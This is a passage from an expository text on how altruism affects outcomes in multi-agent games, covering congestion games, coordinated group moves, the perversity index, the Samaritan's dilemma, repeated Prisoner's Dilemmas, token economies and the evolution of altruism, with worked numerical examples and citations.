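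These are worst cases, and they do not show how often learners would end up in such outcomes. The two-driver example suggests that the very worst outcomes may be fragile. If the lane takes L minutes, with L no more than 2, the total time with both drivers on the detours is 1 + L times the minimum, and an altruist's switch raises it by 2 − L minutes. The altruist's reason to stay therefore disappears as the outcome approaches three times the minimum. At L = 2, a driver who happened to try the direct road would leave the total at 6 minutes, and the other driver could then bring it down to 2. At L = 1.5, the outcome is only 2.5 times the minimum, but switching adds half a minute to the total.

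### Letting groups change plans together

Both drivers would be better off if they left their detours at the same time, and Ben and Cara could reach the optimum by moving together. Ferguson and colleagues study full altruists who can make such joint moves. Any group of up to k agents may change their actions together to reduce the total cost to all agents, including those outside the group. An outcome that no such group can improve is a k-strong Nash equilibrium. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when k = 1, and only an optimum qualifies when k = n, because a group can then include all the agents.

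In many games with conflicting interests, no outcome is stable when groups of agents can change their actions together. Full altruists avoid this problem because they share one objective. No group of any size can improve on an optimal outcome, so it is always a k-strong equilibrium.

Ferguson and colleagues calculate the worst case with linear programs, a standard type of optimisation problem. The programs search for costs that make an equilibrium as bad as possible compared with the optimum. They require that groups of each permitted size gain nothing, on average, by switching to their part of the optimum. The researchers plot the results for several types of congestion cost, and the worst case improves as k grows in all of them. For linear costs, the programs have a simple exact solution:

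k-strong price of anarchy = 3 − 2(k − 1)/(n − 1)

The table applies this to 21 agents.

| Largest group that can move together | Worst case, relative to the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 2.5 |
| 11 | 2 |
| 21 | 1 |

Altruists must therefore be able to coordinate in groups of six just to match the guarantee for selfish agents acting alone. With groups of eleven, the guarantee is slightly better than 2.012, which is about the best that any redesign of the individual agents' objectives can achieve. The guarantee depends on the group's share of the population, so among 101 agents, letting pairs move together only reduces the worst case from 3 to 2.98.

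The groups must also have the right objective. Chen and colleagues cite work by Hayrapetyan and co-authors on drivers who form coalitions to minimise their members' combined cost. These coalitions can make the equilibrium worse for society than if every driver had acted alone.

Joint moves take more computation than individual ones. *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) analyses a procedure in which every group of k agents takes a turn at choosing its best joint action. Each change raises welfare, so the process must eventually stop at a k-strong equilibrium. With 21 agents and two actions each, one round takes 42 welfare calculations if agents move alone and about 3.5 million if they move in groups of six, because there are 54,264 such groups with 64 joint actions each.

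The total number of calculations also depends on the number of rounds, and larger groups rule out more outcomes in each round. Ferguson and colleagues prove an upper limit on this total. The limit doubles with each extra group member if agents have two actions, but rises by only about 11% if they have ten. Even when agents move alone, the limit grows exponentially with the number of agents, so the process can be slow whatever the group size.

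For this reason, the researchers also examine how well agents do before they reach an equilibrium. In their second procedure, randomly chosen groups update their actions at irregular times. The agents still reach a k-strong equilibrium with probability 1, and the researchers prove a lower bound on the agents' average welfare along the way. This bound is often higher when larger groups move more frequently.

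## When partial altruism does worse than selfishness

If every driver in a continuum is fully altruistic, total travel time is as low as it can be. Real traffic is more likely to be a mixture, such as altruistic self-driving cars sharing the roads with selfish commuters. Brown finds that such a mixture can do worse than a population with no altruists at all. A population in which everyone is only mildly altruistic can also do worse.

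### Half the drivers are altruists

In Brown's example, half the drivers are fully altruistic and half are selfish. Road 1 always takes 2 hours, road 2 takes 2x hours when a fraction x of all drivers use it, and road 3 always takes 1 hour. Selfish drivers may use any road, but altruists may use only roads 1 and 2.

An altruist on road 2 counts its own 2x hours plus the 2x hours of delay it causes, so it compares 4x hours with the 2 hours on road 1. The two are equal when half of all drivers are on road 2, and altruists are then willing to use either road. Selfish drivers are indifferent between roads 2 and 3 at that point, because both take 1 hour.

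| Population | Drivers limited to roads 1 and 2 | Other drivers | Average hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All selfish | Road 2, 1 hour | Road 3, 1 hour | 1 |
| Half altruistic, good equilibrium | Road 2, 1 hour | Road 3, 1 hour | 1 |
| Half altruistic, bad equilibrium | Road 1, 2 hours | Road 2, 1 hour | 1.5 |

In the bad equilibrium, the altruists stay off road 2 to spare others the delay, and selfish drivers take their places. Nobody benefits, because those selfish drivers could have taken road 3 in 1 hour. The selfish outcome was already the best possible, given who may use which road.

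The good equilibrium requires altruists to be indifferent between the two roads. If road 1 takes 1.9 hours instead of 2, altruists strictly prefer it whenever half the drivers are on road 2. They leave road 2, selfish drivers take their place, and only the bad equilibrium remains, with an average travel time of 1.45 hours.

The perversity index measures this kind of harm. For a class of games, it is the highest possible ratio of the total cost in an equilibrium with some altruists to the total cost if everyone were selfish. Brown calculates it for series-parallel networks, which are built up by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. If each road's travel time is a polynomial of degree p with no negative coefficients, and a share r of drivers is selfish, the index is

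1 + p·r for r up to ½, and 1 + p(1 − r) for r above ½

The index peaks at 1 + p/2, when the population is evenly split. The table compares it with the price of anarchy for selfish drivers.

| Degree p | Index, 10% or 90% selfish | Index, 50% selfish | Price of anarchy, all selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 3 | 2.15 |

With p = 1, a mixed population has a worse price of anarchy than a selfish one whenever between a third and two-thirds of drivers are selfish. This range is wider for steeper delays.

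The two halves of the formula limit the damage in different ways. On a road of degree p, an extra driver delays the others by at most p times the driver's own travel time. Only selfish drivers ignore these delays, so a small selfish group can do only limited harm. Altruists will accept a trip up to p + 1 times as long to avoid delaying others, but a small group of them adds little to the total. In Brown's example, an altruist's sacrifice is wasted only if a selfish driver takes the altruist's place, so the loss depends on the size of the smaller group.

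The proof assumes that all trips would take equally long if everyone were selfish, and that selfish drivers are never worse off when others become altruistic. Both assumptions hold in the three-road example, but neither is guaranteed when some routes are open only to some drivers, so the formula is most reliable for networks like the one in the example. Road tolls that some drivers ignore can cause the same harm, because the drivers who respond to them act like altruists.

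### When every road is open to everyone

If the altruists could use road 3, they would take it and the average would stay at 1 hour. Brown and Jason Marden had already shown that adding altruists never increases total travel time when everyone may use every road and the roads are parallel, meaning that each runs directly from the start to the destination.

Partial altruism can also reduce total travel time considerably. In Pigou's example of a narrow road and a wide one, if a quarter of drivers are altruists, they take the wide road, and the average trip falls from 60 minutes to about 49. If half are altruists, it falls to 45 minutes, the optimum, so making the remaining drivers altruistic would not reduce it further.

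In *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Hill and Brown (2024) try to extend the guarantee to all series-parallel networks. They require that every driver can use every route the roads can form.

Closing a route can cause harm even if it is closed to everyone. In a network like one of theirs, drivers choose twice in a row between a road that takes x hours, where x is the amount of traffic on it, and one that takes 1 hour, but nobody may take the 1-hour road both times. A bypass takes 3 hours. With two units of traffic, selfish drivers use each kind of road once and spend 2 hours each, for a total of 4. If half of them become altruists, there is an equilibrium in which the altruists spend 3 hours on the bypass and the selfish drivers spend 2 hours taking the x-hour road both times, for a total of 5.

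Harm is still possible when every route is open, so Hill and Brown's theorem is too strong. Suppose 75,000 drivers can either take road A or B and then road C or D, or use a bypass for the whole trip. Of these drivers, 4,000 may become altruists. In the table, x is the number of drivers on a road, in thousands.

| Road | Minutes | Traffic, all selfish | Traffic, 4,000 altruists |
|---|---|---|---|
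| A | x | 23 | 21 |
| B | 41 | 0 | 4 (altruists) |
| C | 17 + x | 3 | 4 (altruists) |
| D | x | 20 | 21 |
| Bypass | 17 + x/2 | 52 | 50 |

If all 75,000 drivers are selfish, every trip takes 43 minutes. If 4,000 of them are altruists, trips take 42 minutes for the selfish drivers and 62 for the altruists. The 71,000 selfish drivers save a minute each, but the altruists lose 19 minutes each, so total travel time rises from 3,225,000 to 3,230,000 minutes.

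The altruists are following their preferences correctly. Counting the delay to others, their route comes to 66 minutes, and the best alternatives come to 67. But when they leave road A, some selfish drivers switch to it from the bypass and add to the traffic on road D. The altruists don't account for this reaction. The increase is only about 0.2%, far less than in Brown's example, but it shows that the guarantee for parallel roads does not hold for every series-parallel network.

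### Cooperation and defection in a large population

Harm from altruists is not limited to traffic. Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024), in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, study a continuum of agents who each choose to cooperate or defect. An agent's payoff is its average result against the whole population. With the payoffs T, R, P and S from the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a fraction u of agents cooperating, average welfare is

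W = P + (S + T − 2P)u + (R + P − S − T)u²

Selfish agents choose the action with the higher payoff, while altruists choose the action that would raise W if slightly more agents took it. Hill and colleagues prove that altruists can reduce welfare only if W is convex, meaning that R + P > S + T. In such games, pairs of agents who choose the same action do better on average than pairs who choose different ones.

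The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 6, 4, 2 and 1 is safe, because R + P is 6 and S + T is 7. Altruists always cooperate in it. If they make up half the population, average welfare rises from 2 to 3.25.

Hill and colleagues illustrate the harm with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which T = 22, R = 21, P = 20 and S = 1. Joint cooperation is only slightly better than joint defection, and an agent who cooperates alone does far worse than under either. As the share of agents who cooperate rises from zero, welfare falls from 20 to a minimum of about 16 when 47% cooperate, then rises to 21 when all cooperate.

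| Share of altruists | Share cooperating in equilibrium | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 20 |
| 50% | 0%, 47% or 50% | 20, 16 or 16 |
| 100% | 0%, 47% or 100% | 20, 16 or 21 |

If altruists make up less than 47% of the population, they defect like everyone else and do no harm. Above that share, Hill and colleagues focus on the equilibrium where welfare, W, is at its minimum, 20% lower than with selfish agents. Altruists are indifferent between cooperating and defecting because W is flat at that point. This equilibrium is fragile, since a few more cooperators would give all the altruists a reason to cooperate.

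The harm can persist even without that fragile equilibrium. When half the population is altruistic, full cooperation by the altruists is also an equilibrium, and it is stable under small disturbances. If a few of them defected, welfare would fall slightly below 16, so no altruist has a reason to defect. Welfare would return to 20 only if they all defected together. By the formula for W, full cooperation by the altruists gives lower welfare than universal defection until they make up about 94% of the population.

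### Mixtures that never settle

With a finite number of drivers, a mixture of altruistic and selfish drivers may have no equilibrium unless drivers randomise. Hoefer and Skopalik give an example with three selfish drivers, one full altruist and two identical roads. Each road takes 4 minutes with one driver, 8 with two, 9 with three and 11 with four.

1. With two drivers on each road, the total is 32 minutes. If the altruist changes roads, the total becomes 3 · 9 + 4 = 31, so it does.
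2. A selfish driver on the crowded road now takes 9 minutes and would take 8 on the other road, so it switches.
3. There are two drivers on each road again, and the altruist moves back.

The other ways of dividing the drivers aren't stable either. The cycle depends on how the delay grows with the number of drivers. A third driver adds only 1 minute to each trip, which makes crowding three cars together look good to the altruist but bad to the people in them.

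It can also be hard to tell whether a given game has an equilibrium. Hoefer and Skopalik prove that this is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. They convert each logical formula into a traffic problem that has an equilibrium only if some choice of true and false values makes the formula true. The result holds even if everyone has the same start and destination, each driver is either fully altruistic or selfish, and delays are at most quadratic.

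Delays that are affine, meaning a constant plus a multiple of the traffic, avoid the problem, because even unequally altruistic drivers then have a potential. Let C be the total travel time and let t_i be the time driver i's route would take with no other cars on it. For affine delays, Rosenthal's potential for selfish drivers is

½C + ½(t_1 + t_2 + … + t_n)

For the four drivers with three on the narrow road, this gives ½ · 13 + ½ · (1 + 1 + 1 + 4) = 10, as before. When driver i switches routes, the only t that changes is its own. If its altruism weight is α_i, its altruistic cost changes by

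½(1 + α_i)ΔC + ½(1 − α_i)Δt_i

Dividing by ½(1 + α_i) leaves ΔC plus a term that depends only on driver i's own choice. All the drivers are therefore lowering the same function:

C + Σ t_i(1 − α_i)/(1 + α_i), summing over all drivers

If drivers take turns switching to routes they prefer, they must eventually reach an equilibrium, but the number of switches can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. With steeper delays, the gap between Rosenthal's potential and ½C depends on how many drivers share each road, so it can no longer be written as a sum of one term per driver.

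A planner might instead ask how many altruists are needed to keep the best outcome stable. Hoefer and Skopalik show how to find the minimum number efficiently if each driver uses a single road and the planner knows how many cars should be on each one. When routes can include several roads, it is NP-hard to tell whether any altruists are needed, even with just three drivers and linear delays.

### When everyone is mildly altruistic

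Altruism can do harm even when all agents have the same altruism weight α. In *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, Milchtaich (2012) follows the equilibrium of a single game as the shared α rises. By contrast, the worst-case price of anarchy for a class of games may come from a different game at each α.

One of Milchtaich's games resembles rock–paper–scissors. Two agents each choose A, B or C, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The table gives the payoff of the agent choosing the row.

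| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| B | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 |

For any α between −1 and ½, the game has one equilibrium, in which both agents randomise over all three actions.

| α | Plays A | Plays B | Plays C | Average payoff per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 31% | 28% | 41% | 0.072 |
| 0 | 34% | 28% | 38% | 0.069 |
| 0.25 | 41% | 26% | 33% | 0.058 |
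| 0.4 | 49% | 23% | 28% | 0.038 |

Mildly altruistic agents do worse than selfish ones, and mildly spiteful agents (α = −0.25) do better than both. But strong altruism can help. At α = 1, there is an equilibrium in which both agents play A half the time and B half the time, and average 0.25 each.

The harm comes from how the agents respond to each other. Their payoffs add up to 1 if one plays B and the other plays A or C, to −1 if one plays A and the other C, and to 0 if both play the same action. Altruism therefore makes B more attractive. If the other agent still played the selfish mixture, an agent with α = 0.25 would get an altruistic utility of 0.23 from B and about 0.03 from A or C. But the more often agents play B, the better A becomes as a reply. Agents will randomise over all three actions only if they are equally attractive, so A has to become common enough to cancel B's added appeal.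 As a result, the agents play B slightly less than selfish agents would.

### When more altruism is sure to help

Milchtaich's main result is that more altruism cannot reduce welfare if the equilibria involved are stable in a particular sense. In a symmetric game with two agents, strategy y is stable if an agent would lower its utility on average by switching from y to any other strategy z when the other agent is equally likely to be playing y or z. The general result requires this only for strategies z close to y.

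The proof is short if the condition holds for all z. Let y be stable at a weight α, and let z be stable at a higher weight β. When an agent switches from y to z, let D be the average change in its own material payoff and E the average change in the total. The switch is bad for an agent with weight α, while switching back is bad for one with weight β:

(1 − α)D + αE < 0

(1 − β)D + βE > 0

If we multiply the first line by (1 − β) and the second by (1 − α), then subtract, D cancels and we are left with (β − α)E > 0. Because the game is symmetric, E is half the difference in total payoff between both agents playing z and both playing y. The more altruistic pair therefore does better.

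This condition always holds at equilibrium if switching to an action becomes less profitable when the other agent switches to it too. In games with two actions, this means that R + P is less than S + T, the same inequality that makes W concave in Hill and colleagues' model. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 6, 4, 2 and 1 satisfies the inequality, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

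Altruism can backfire if switching becomes more profitable when the other agent switches too. Milchtaich shows this with two firms that have no production costs, choose how much to produce, and face a demand curve that gives them two equilibria. Only the firms' profits count as welfare. The table uses Milchtaich's demand curve to compare selfish firms with firms that give each other's profit a weight of 0.05.

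| Equilibrium | Output per firm, α = 0 | Output per firm, α = 0.05 | Profit per firm, α = 0 | Profit per firm, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low output | 1.25 | 0.73 | 0.159 | 0.268 |
| High output | 3.9 | 13.4 | 0.050 | 0.015 |

For any given output by its rival, an altruistic firm wants to produce less, because extra output lowers the rival's price. At the low-output equilibrium, altruism reduces both firms' output, as expected. Near the high-output equilibrium, however, a firm's best reply rises by more than one unit for each extra unit its rival produces. Altruism still lowers both firms' best replies, so the equilibrium moves to a higher output, where this steeper response offsets the reduction.

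The high-output result is a weaker warning than it looks because the equilibrium is unstable. Firms that started there and became slightly altruistic would first cut their output. Each firm's cut would then lead the other to make a larger one, and both would move towards the better equilibrium. We can therefore infer little from the high-output equilibrium about where agents will end up.

The three-action game is more worrying. Its equilibrium fails Milchtaich's stability condition, but a population still reaches it from any starting mixture of all three actions under the replicator dynamics, a standard model in which actions that do better than average become more common. Agents that learn in a similar way could therefore settle into an equilibrium where mild altruism makes them all worse off.

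Traffic with a continuum of drivers does not have this problem if everyone is equally altruistic. Milchtaich (2021), in *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games*, proves that raising the shared α then never increases total travel time. This is because the drivers minimise a mix of the selfish potential and total travel time, and a higher α gives total travel time more weight. In Brown's three-road example, the average stays at 1 hour for any shared α. The guarantee does not extend to atomic congestion games, where traffic is made up of whole cars. Milchtaich finds that some of these games have suboptimal equilibria only when α is large.

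## Exploitation, weakened threats and lost incentives

In the games so far, agents treated each other's actions as fixed when they chose their own. When agents move in sequence or meet repeatedly, they can anticipate how an altruist will respond. A selfish agent may then help the group because it expects a reward, or stop working because it expects help.

### Rotten kids and Samaritans

The economist Gary Becker proposed and named the rotten kid theorem in 1974. It claims that if the head of a household cares about the other members and gives money to all of them, even selfish members will do whatever maximises the family's total income (Bergstrom, 2005, *The Rotten Kid Theorem*).

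Suppose a parent has $100 and a selfish child has $20. Each person's payoff is the logarithm of the money they end up with, and the parent weights the child's payoff by α = ½. The parent will give money until the child has a third of the family's total. Before the parent decides on a gift, the child can do a favour that raises the parent's income by $40 but costs the child $10.

| Child's choice | Before the gift (parent, child) | Gift | After the gift (parent, child) |
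|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | $100, $20 | $20 | $80, $40 |
| Does the favour | $140, $10 | $40 | $100, $50 |

The child does the favour to end up with $50 instead of $40. This works only if the parent gives last. If the parent hands over $20 at the start, the favour costs the child $10, so the child doesn't do it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer made this point by citing *King Lear*, in which a father gives everything to his daughters too early.

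James Buchanan's Samaritan's dilemma (1975) leads to the opposite advice. Suppose a donor with the same preferences as the parent has $110, and a recipient has $10 and can earn another $30 from a job. The job lowers the recipient's payoff by ½, so the recipient will take it only if it raises their final amount of money by at least 65%.

| Recipient's choice | Before the gift (donor, recipient) | Gift | After the gift (donor, recipient) |
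|---|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | $110, $10 | $30 | $80, $40 |
| Takes the job | $110, $40 | $10 | $100, $50 |

If the donor gives last, the job raises the recipient's money by only 25%, from $40 to $50, so the recipient stays idle. If the donor gives $10 first and can credibly refuse to give more, the job raises the recipient's money from $20 to $50, so the recipient takes the job. The donor prefers this outcome, even after counting the recipient's dislike of the job.

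The idle outcome is also wasteful. If the recipient took the job and the donor gave $27, they would have $83 and $67, and both would be better off than with $80 and $40. But the recipient cannot count on getting $27, because a donor who sees the recipient working will want to give only $10. *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid* (Dijkstra, 2002) proves more generally that if an altruist who moves last cannot get its preferred outcome, the outcome is not Pareto optimal either.

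Dijkstra (2007), in *Samaritan versus rotten kid*, a later version of the paper, gives the conditions under which each order of moves lets the altruist reach its preferred outcome, whatever the exact form of its concern for others:

- Moving first works if and only if a selfish agent's action has no net effect on anyone else's payoff at the margin. Given the gift, the job affects only the recipient. The child's favour fails the condition because it benefits the parent.
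- Moving last works if and only if a selfish agent cannot manipulate the price of its own payoff, which is how much the altruist must give up to raise that payoff by one unit. In the family, only money matters, and an extra dollar for the child always costs the parent a dollar. The recipient can lower the price by staying idle, because a gift raises a poorer person's payoff by more.

The condition for moving last is demanding. Bergstrom (1989), in *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*, had already shown that Becker's claim fails unless payoffs are transferable between family members in a suitable way. When the altruist gives money, Dijkstra's version requires each person's payoff to have the form

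A · money + B_i

where A and B_i may depend on everyone's actions, but A must be the same for all. The selfish agents then maximise total family income, which serves as a potential for their game. Leisure, health or risk can easily break the condition.

Dijkstra points out that a government that maximises social welfare is in the altruist's position, with private citizens as the selfish agents. Where the Samaritan's dilemma applies, such a government has to commit to a policy in advance, but its concern for welfare makes the commitment hard to keep.

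### Bernheim and Stark's three objections

Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argue that altruism does not always benefit families and other groups. They argue that it can worsen the set of utilities a group can achieve, invites exploitation, and makes agreements hard to enforce because altruists are reluctant to punish.

The objection about achievable utilities depends on the scale used to measure utility. Suppose two people divide 10 units, and each puts a weight of ¾ on their own share and ¼ on the other's. Each person's utility can then be at most 7.5, whereas a selfish person who got everything would have 10. Rescaling the same preferences to u_i + ⅓u_j raises the maximum back to 10. Altruism can make people feel worse about an outcome, but it does not shrink the set of material payoffs available to them, which here still includes every division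 of the 10 units.

Exploitation can reduce material payoffs, as in the example of the donor and recipient, and it can also happen between altruists. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, describe a model by Assar Lindbeck and Weibull in which people save too little for old age because they expect others to help. Everyone would be better off if they could all commit to not helping. *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* argues that altruists may also take undesirable actions to discourage later exploitation. For example, a parent might spend too much now so that there is less for a child to ask for.

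### Punishment in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Even selfish agents can cooperate if they meet repeatedly, because each can threaten to retaliate. Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma over and over with no fixed end, with payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 1 in each round. The discount factor δ is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now, so a more patient agent has a higher δ.

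The simplest threat is the grim trigger, in which both agents cooperate until one defects, and then both defect forever. A selfish agent that defects gets 6 instead of 4 in that round, but 2 instead of 4 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore stable if δ is at least 0.5.

Altruism reduces the temptation to defect, because defecting hurts the other agent. It also makes the punishment for defecting milder, and can mean that the threat of punishment is no longer credible. Once α exceeds ¼, an agent facing a defector would rather cooperate, so neither agent can believe that both will defect forever. When α is at least ⅔, cooperation does not require a threat of punishment.

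Alger and Weibull analyse a game with different payoffs but the same two thresholds. They conclude that cooperation is impossible between ¼ and ⅔, however patient the agents are. This holds for the grim trigger, the only strategy they consider in that game, but not for every form of punishment.

Between the two thresholds, the agents can use the lopsided equilibrium of a single round as a one-sided punishment: whoever defects first must cooperate from then on, while the other agent defects. Both will carry this out, because each is already choosing its best reply. At α = 0.3, the relevant altruistic utilities per round are:

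- 4 + 0.3 · 4 = 5.2 for joint cooperation
- 6 + 0.3 · 1 = 6.3 for defecting against a cooperator
- 1 + 0.3 · 6 = 2.8 for cooperating against a defector

An agent keeps cooperating if 5.2 ≥ (1 − δ) · 6.3 + δ · 2.8, which means δ must be at least 1.1/3.5, or about 0.31. No strategy can make cooperation stable at a lower δ, because an agent can always secure at least 2.8 per round by cooperating, however the others punish it. Selfish agents need a δ of at least 0.5, because each can always secure at least 2 per round by defecting.

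| Altruism weight | Punishment | Lowest δ for lasting cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both defect | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | Both defect | 0.44 |
| ¼ | Either | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | Only the victim defects | 0.31 |
| ½ | Only the victim defects | 0.20 |
| ⅔ or more | None needed | 0 |

In this game, more altruism always makes cooperation easier to sustain, provided the agents change the punishment at α = ¼. The one-sided punishment also wastes less, with a total payoff of 7 per round instead of 4. But the agents must agree on who defected first. The punisher receives 6 per round instead of 4, so an agent could gain by falsely accusing the other.

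### Where altruism does weaken cooperation

Bernheim and Stark's objection has more force when agents can choose how much to cooperate. In their repeated sharing game, two people choose numbers x and y between 0 and 0.99, where a higher number means taking more for oneself. With the settings that Alger and Weibull use, the first person's material payoff is the fourth root of x(1 − y), and the second person's is the fourth root of y(1 − x). Their combined payoff is highest at x = y = ½. If either takes more, both play the single-round equilibrium in every later round.

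The table applies Alger and Weibull's formulas. (They say that altruism of 1/9 raises the required discount factor by 40%, but their formula gives an increase of about a third.)

| Altruism weight | δ needed for cooperation | Payoff each if cooperation fails | Payoff each with cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 1/9 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| ½ | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Altruists need more patience to sustain the best outcome, because their fallback is good and the threat of returning to it is therefore weak. They also lose less if they lack that patience. At α = ½, they get 97% of the cooperative payoff even if no threat works. A little altruism could still hurt a group of moderately patient agents. At δ = 0.3, selfish agents can sustain a payoff of 0.71 each with this punishment, while agents with α = 1/9 get 0.55.

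Altruism can make cooperation easier or harder, depending on the cost of cooperating. Nakao (2008), in *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?*, studies two agents who repeatedly choose how large a gift to give each other. A gift of size a is worth a to the receiver and costs the giver c(a). If c(a) = a², cooperation becomes steadily easier as altruism increases. If c(a) = a⁴, a little altruism makes cooperation harder, and it is hardest to sustain at intermediate levels of altruism.

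The difference arises because small gifts cost almost nothing when c(a) = a⁴, so even slightly altruistic agents give them without an agreement. At α = 0.05, agents in a single round give 37% of the best possible gift, compared with 5% when c(a) = a². Ending the agreement is therefore a much weaker punishment. When c(a) = a⁴, agents with α = 0.05 need a discount factor of about 0.35 to sustain the best possible gifts, compared with 0.25 for selfish agents.

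Nakao cites evidence from group lending, in which borrowers are responsible for each other's debts. A study in Thailand and a historical comparison of Germany and Ireland suggest that socially close groups may repay less reliably, perhaps because their members are reluctant to penalise defaulters. This fits the theory, but close social ties are not the same as altruism and could affect repayment in other ways.

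### When altruists crash a token economy

Altruists can also remove other agents' reasons to work. *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) studies exchanges where members pay each other in tokens, or scrip. File-sharing networks can use tokens to discourage free riding, because members must provide files to earn the tokens they need for downloads.

A token system can work badly with too few tokens or too many. Kash and colleagues describe a babysitting co-operative on Capitol Hill in Washington whose members paid each other in coupons. When coupons were scarce, couples saved them and stayed at home, so nobody could earn more. The co-operative issued more coupons and babysitting picked up again. Eventually it issued so many that most couples felt rich and no longer wanted to babysit.

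In the model, agents request services at random times and pay one token for each. They volunteer to work until they have saved enough tokens. An altruist always volunteers, even if the requester cannot pay. Free help makes tokens less useful, so the other agents want to hold fewer of them. If the number in circulation stays the same, there comes a point where nobody will work for another token. Altruists therefore have the same effect on the system as extra tokens.

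Kash and colleagues prove that the other agents' welfare rises with the share of requests that altruists meet, until the system crashes. Suppose a service raises the receiver's welfare by 1 and lowers the provider's by 0.1. If altruists meet 30% of requests and paid work covers the rest, the other agents gain an average of 0.3 · 1 + 0.7 · 0.9 = 0.93 per request. If the system then crashes, only the altruists still work, and the average falls to 0.3.

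With enough altruists, working for tokens is not worth it, whatever the other agents do. In one example, each agent can meet 1% of requests, makes one request a day and is very patient. Slightly more than 1,145 altruists are enough, even in a much larger network. With that many, only about one request in 100,000 goes unmet if nobody else works. Even added up over an agent's whole future, the value of having tokens for those rare cases is too small to justify working once.

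A crash at this stage does little harm to those who receive free help, so the harmful crashes are those that happen while altruists can meet only some of the demand. But Kash and colleagues exclude the altruists' own payoffs from their welfare figures, so the figures do not show whether the altruists are overburdened. On Gnutella, an early file-sharing network, the top 1% of sharing hosts provided nearly half of all responses.

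The designer can avoid a crash by reducing the number of tokens as the number of altruists grows, or by raising the price of a service, which has the same effect. Welfare is highest just below the point at which the system crashes, so a designer who underestimates the number of altruists may issue too many tokens and cause a crash.

### How much altruism survives selection

If agents with higher material payoffs have more successors, the altruism that survives may not be what is best for the group. *Kinship, Incentives and Evolution* (Alger and Weibull, 2009) examines this with two siblings who share risk. Each chooses how hard to work, which determines the chance of a high output. If one does well and the other badly, the richer one can share.

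Altruism affects effort in two opposing ways. A more altruistic sibling works harder to be able to help, which Alger and Weibull call the empathy effect. But a sibling who expects generous help has less reason to work, which is the free-rider effect. If both siblings become more altruistic, the free-rider effect is stronger just above the level of altruism at which they begin to share, while the empathy effect is stronger close to full altruism.

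The table applies the model to siblings who each produce either 100 or 30 units. It uses logarithmic payoffs from consumption and one of Alger and Weibull's settings for the cost of effort. The last column expresses the gain in material welfare as the percentage increase in consumption that would give selfish siblings the same gain.

| Altruism weight | Chance of high output | Transfer from richer to poorer | Welfare gain over selfish siblings |
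|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 0 | – |
| 0.41 | 55% | 8 | 3.6% |
| ½ | 53% | 13 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 57% | 35 | 8.7% |

Alger and Weibull prove for the model in general that full altruism is best for material welfare. Even moderate altruism helps here, because the benefit of sharing risk outweighs the loss of effort.

To find out which level survives, Alger and Weibull suppose that each child copies the altruism of one parent at random. Nearly everyone has weight α, and a few people have a different weight, α′. A child with the rare weight then has a sibling who shares it about half the time. Let V(x, y) be the average material payoff of someone with altruism x whose sibling has altruism y. The common weight is stable if, for every α′ close to α,

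V(α, α) > ½V(α′, α) + ½V(α′, α′)

If effort is fixed and output varies enough for siblings to share, the only stable weight is ½, which matches Hamilton's rule for siblings. If siblings choose their effort, any stable weight must be below ½, because a slightly less altruistic sibling gains both by giving less and by working less while the other works harder. With the numbers in the table, the stable weight is about 0.41, and siblings get less than half the welfare gain that full altruism would bring.

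Simulations by Alger and Weibull produce lower stable altruism weights in harsher environments, where output varies more or effort is less productive. People there work harder, so extra effort is more of a burden and slacking off is more of a relief.

How agents are paired matters even more. If people were paired with others whose altruism was unrelated to their own, only selfishness would survive in this model. When similar people are more likely to marry each other, siblings are more alike and the stable weight is higher. But full altruism can be stable only if a person with a rare weight always has a sibling who shares it.

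In their 2017 paper, Alger and Weibull cite their own later results suggesting that selection particularly favours a different motive, which they call *Homo moralis*. An agent with this motive gives weight κ to the payoff it would receive if the others acted as it does, and weight 1 − κ to its actual payoff. This can remove a bad equilibrium that altruism leaves in place, such as B in the coordination game that pays 10 each at A and 2 each at B. If its partner chooses B, a *Homo moralis* agent assigns a value of 2 to staying at B and 10κ to switching to A, so it will switch if κ is above 0.2.

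## Which welfare function the weights should serve

An agent can calculate the exact altruism weights, γ_ij = λ_j/λ_i, only after someone has chosen the welfare weights λ. Using these weights also means treating social welfare as a weighted sum rather than an alternative such as a product or the payoff of the worst-off agent. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective ranking, clarifies the assumptions behind each option.

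### Arrow's theorem and comparable payoffs

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a group could rank outcomes using only its members' own rankings, with no information about how strongly they feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out five conditions that a rule for doing this might be expected to meet:

1. It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
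2. It always produces a complete and consistent ranking, so that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
3. If everyone strictly prefers one outcome to another, so does the group.
4. The group's ranking of two outcomes depends only on how its members rank those two.
5. Nobody is a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule meets all five conditions if there are at least three outcomes. Majority voting, for example, fails the second. If three people rank the outcomes A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

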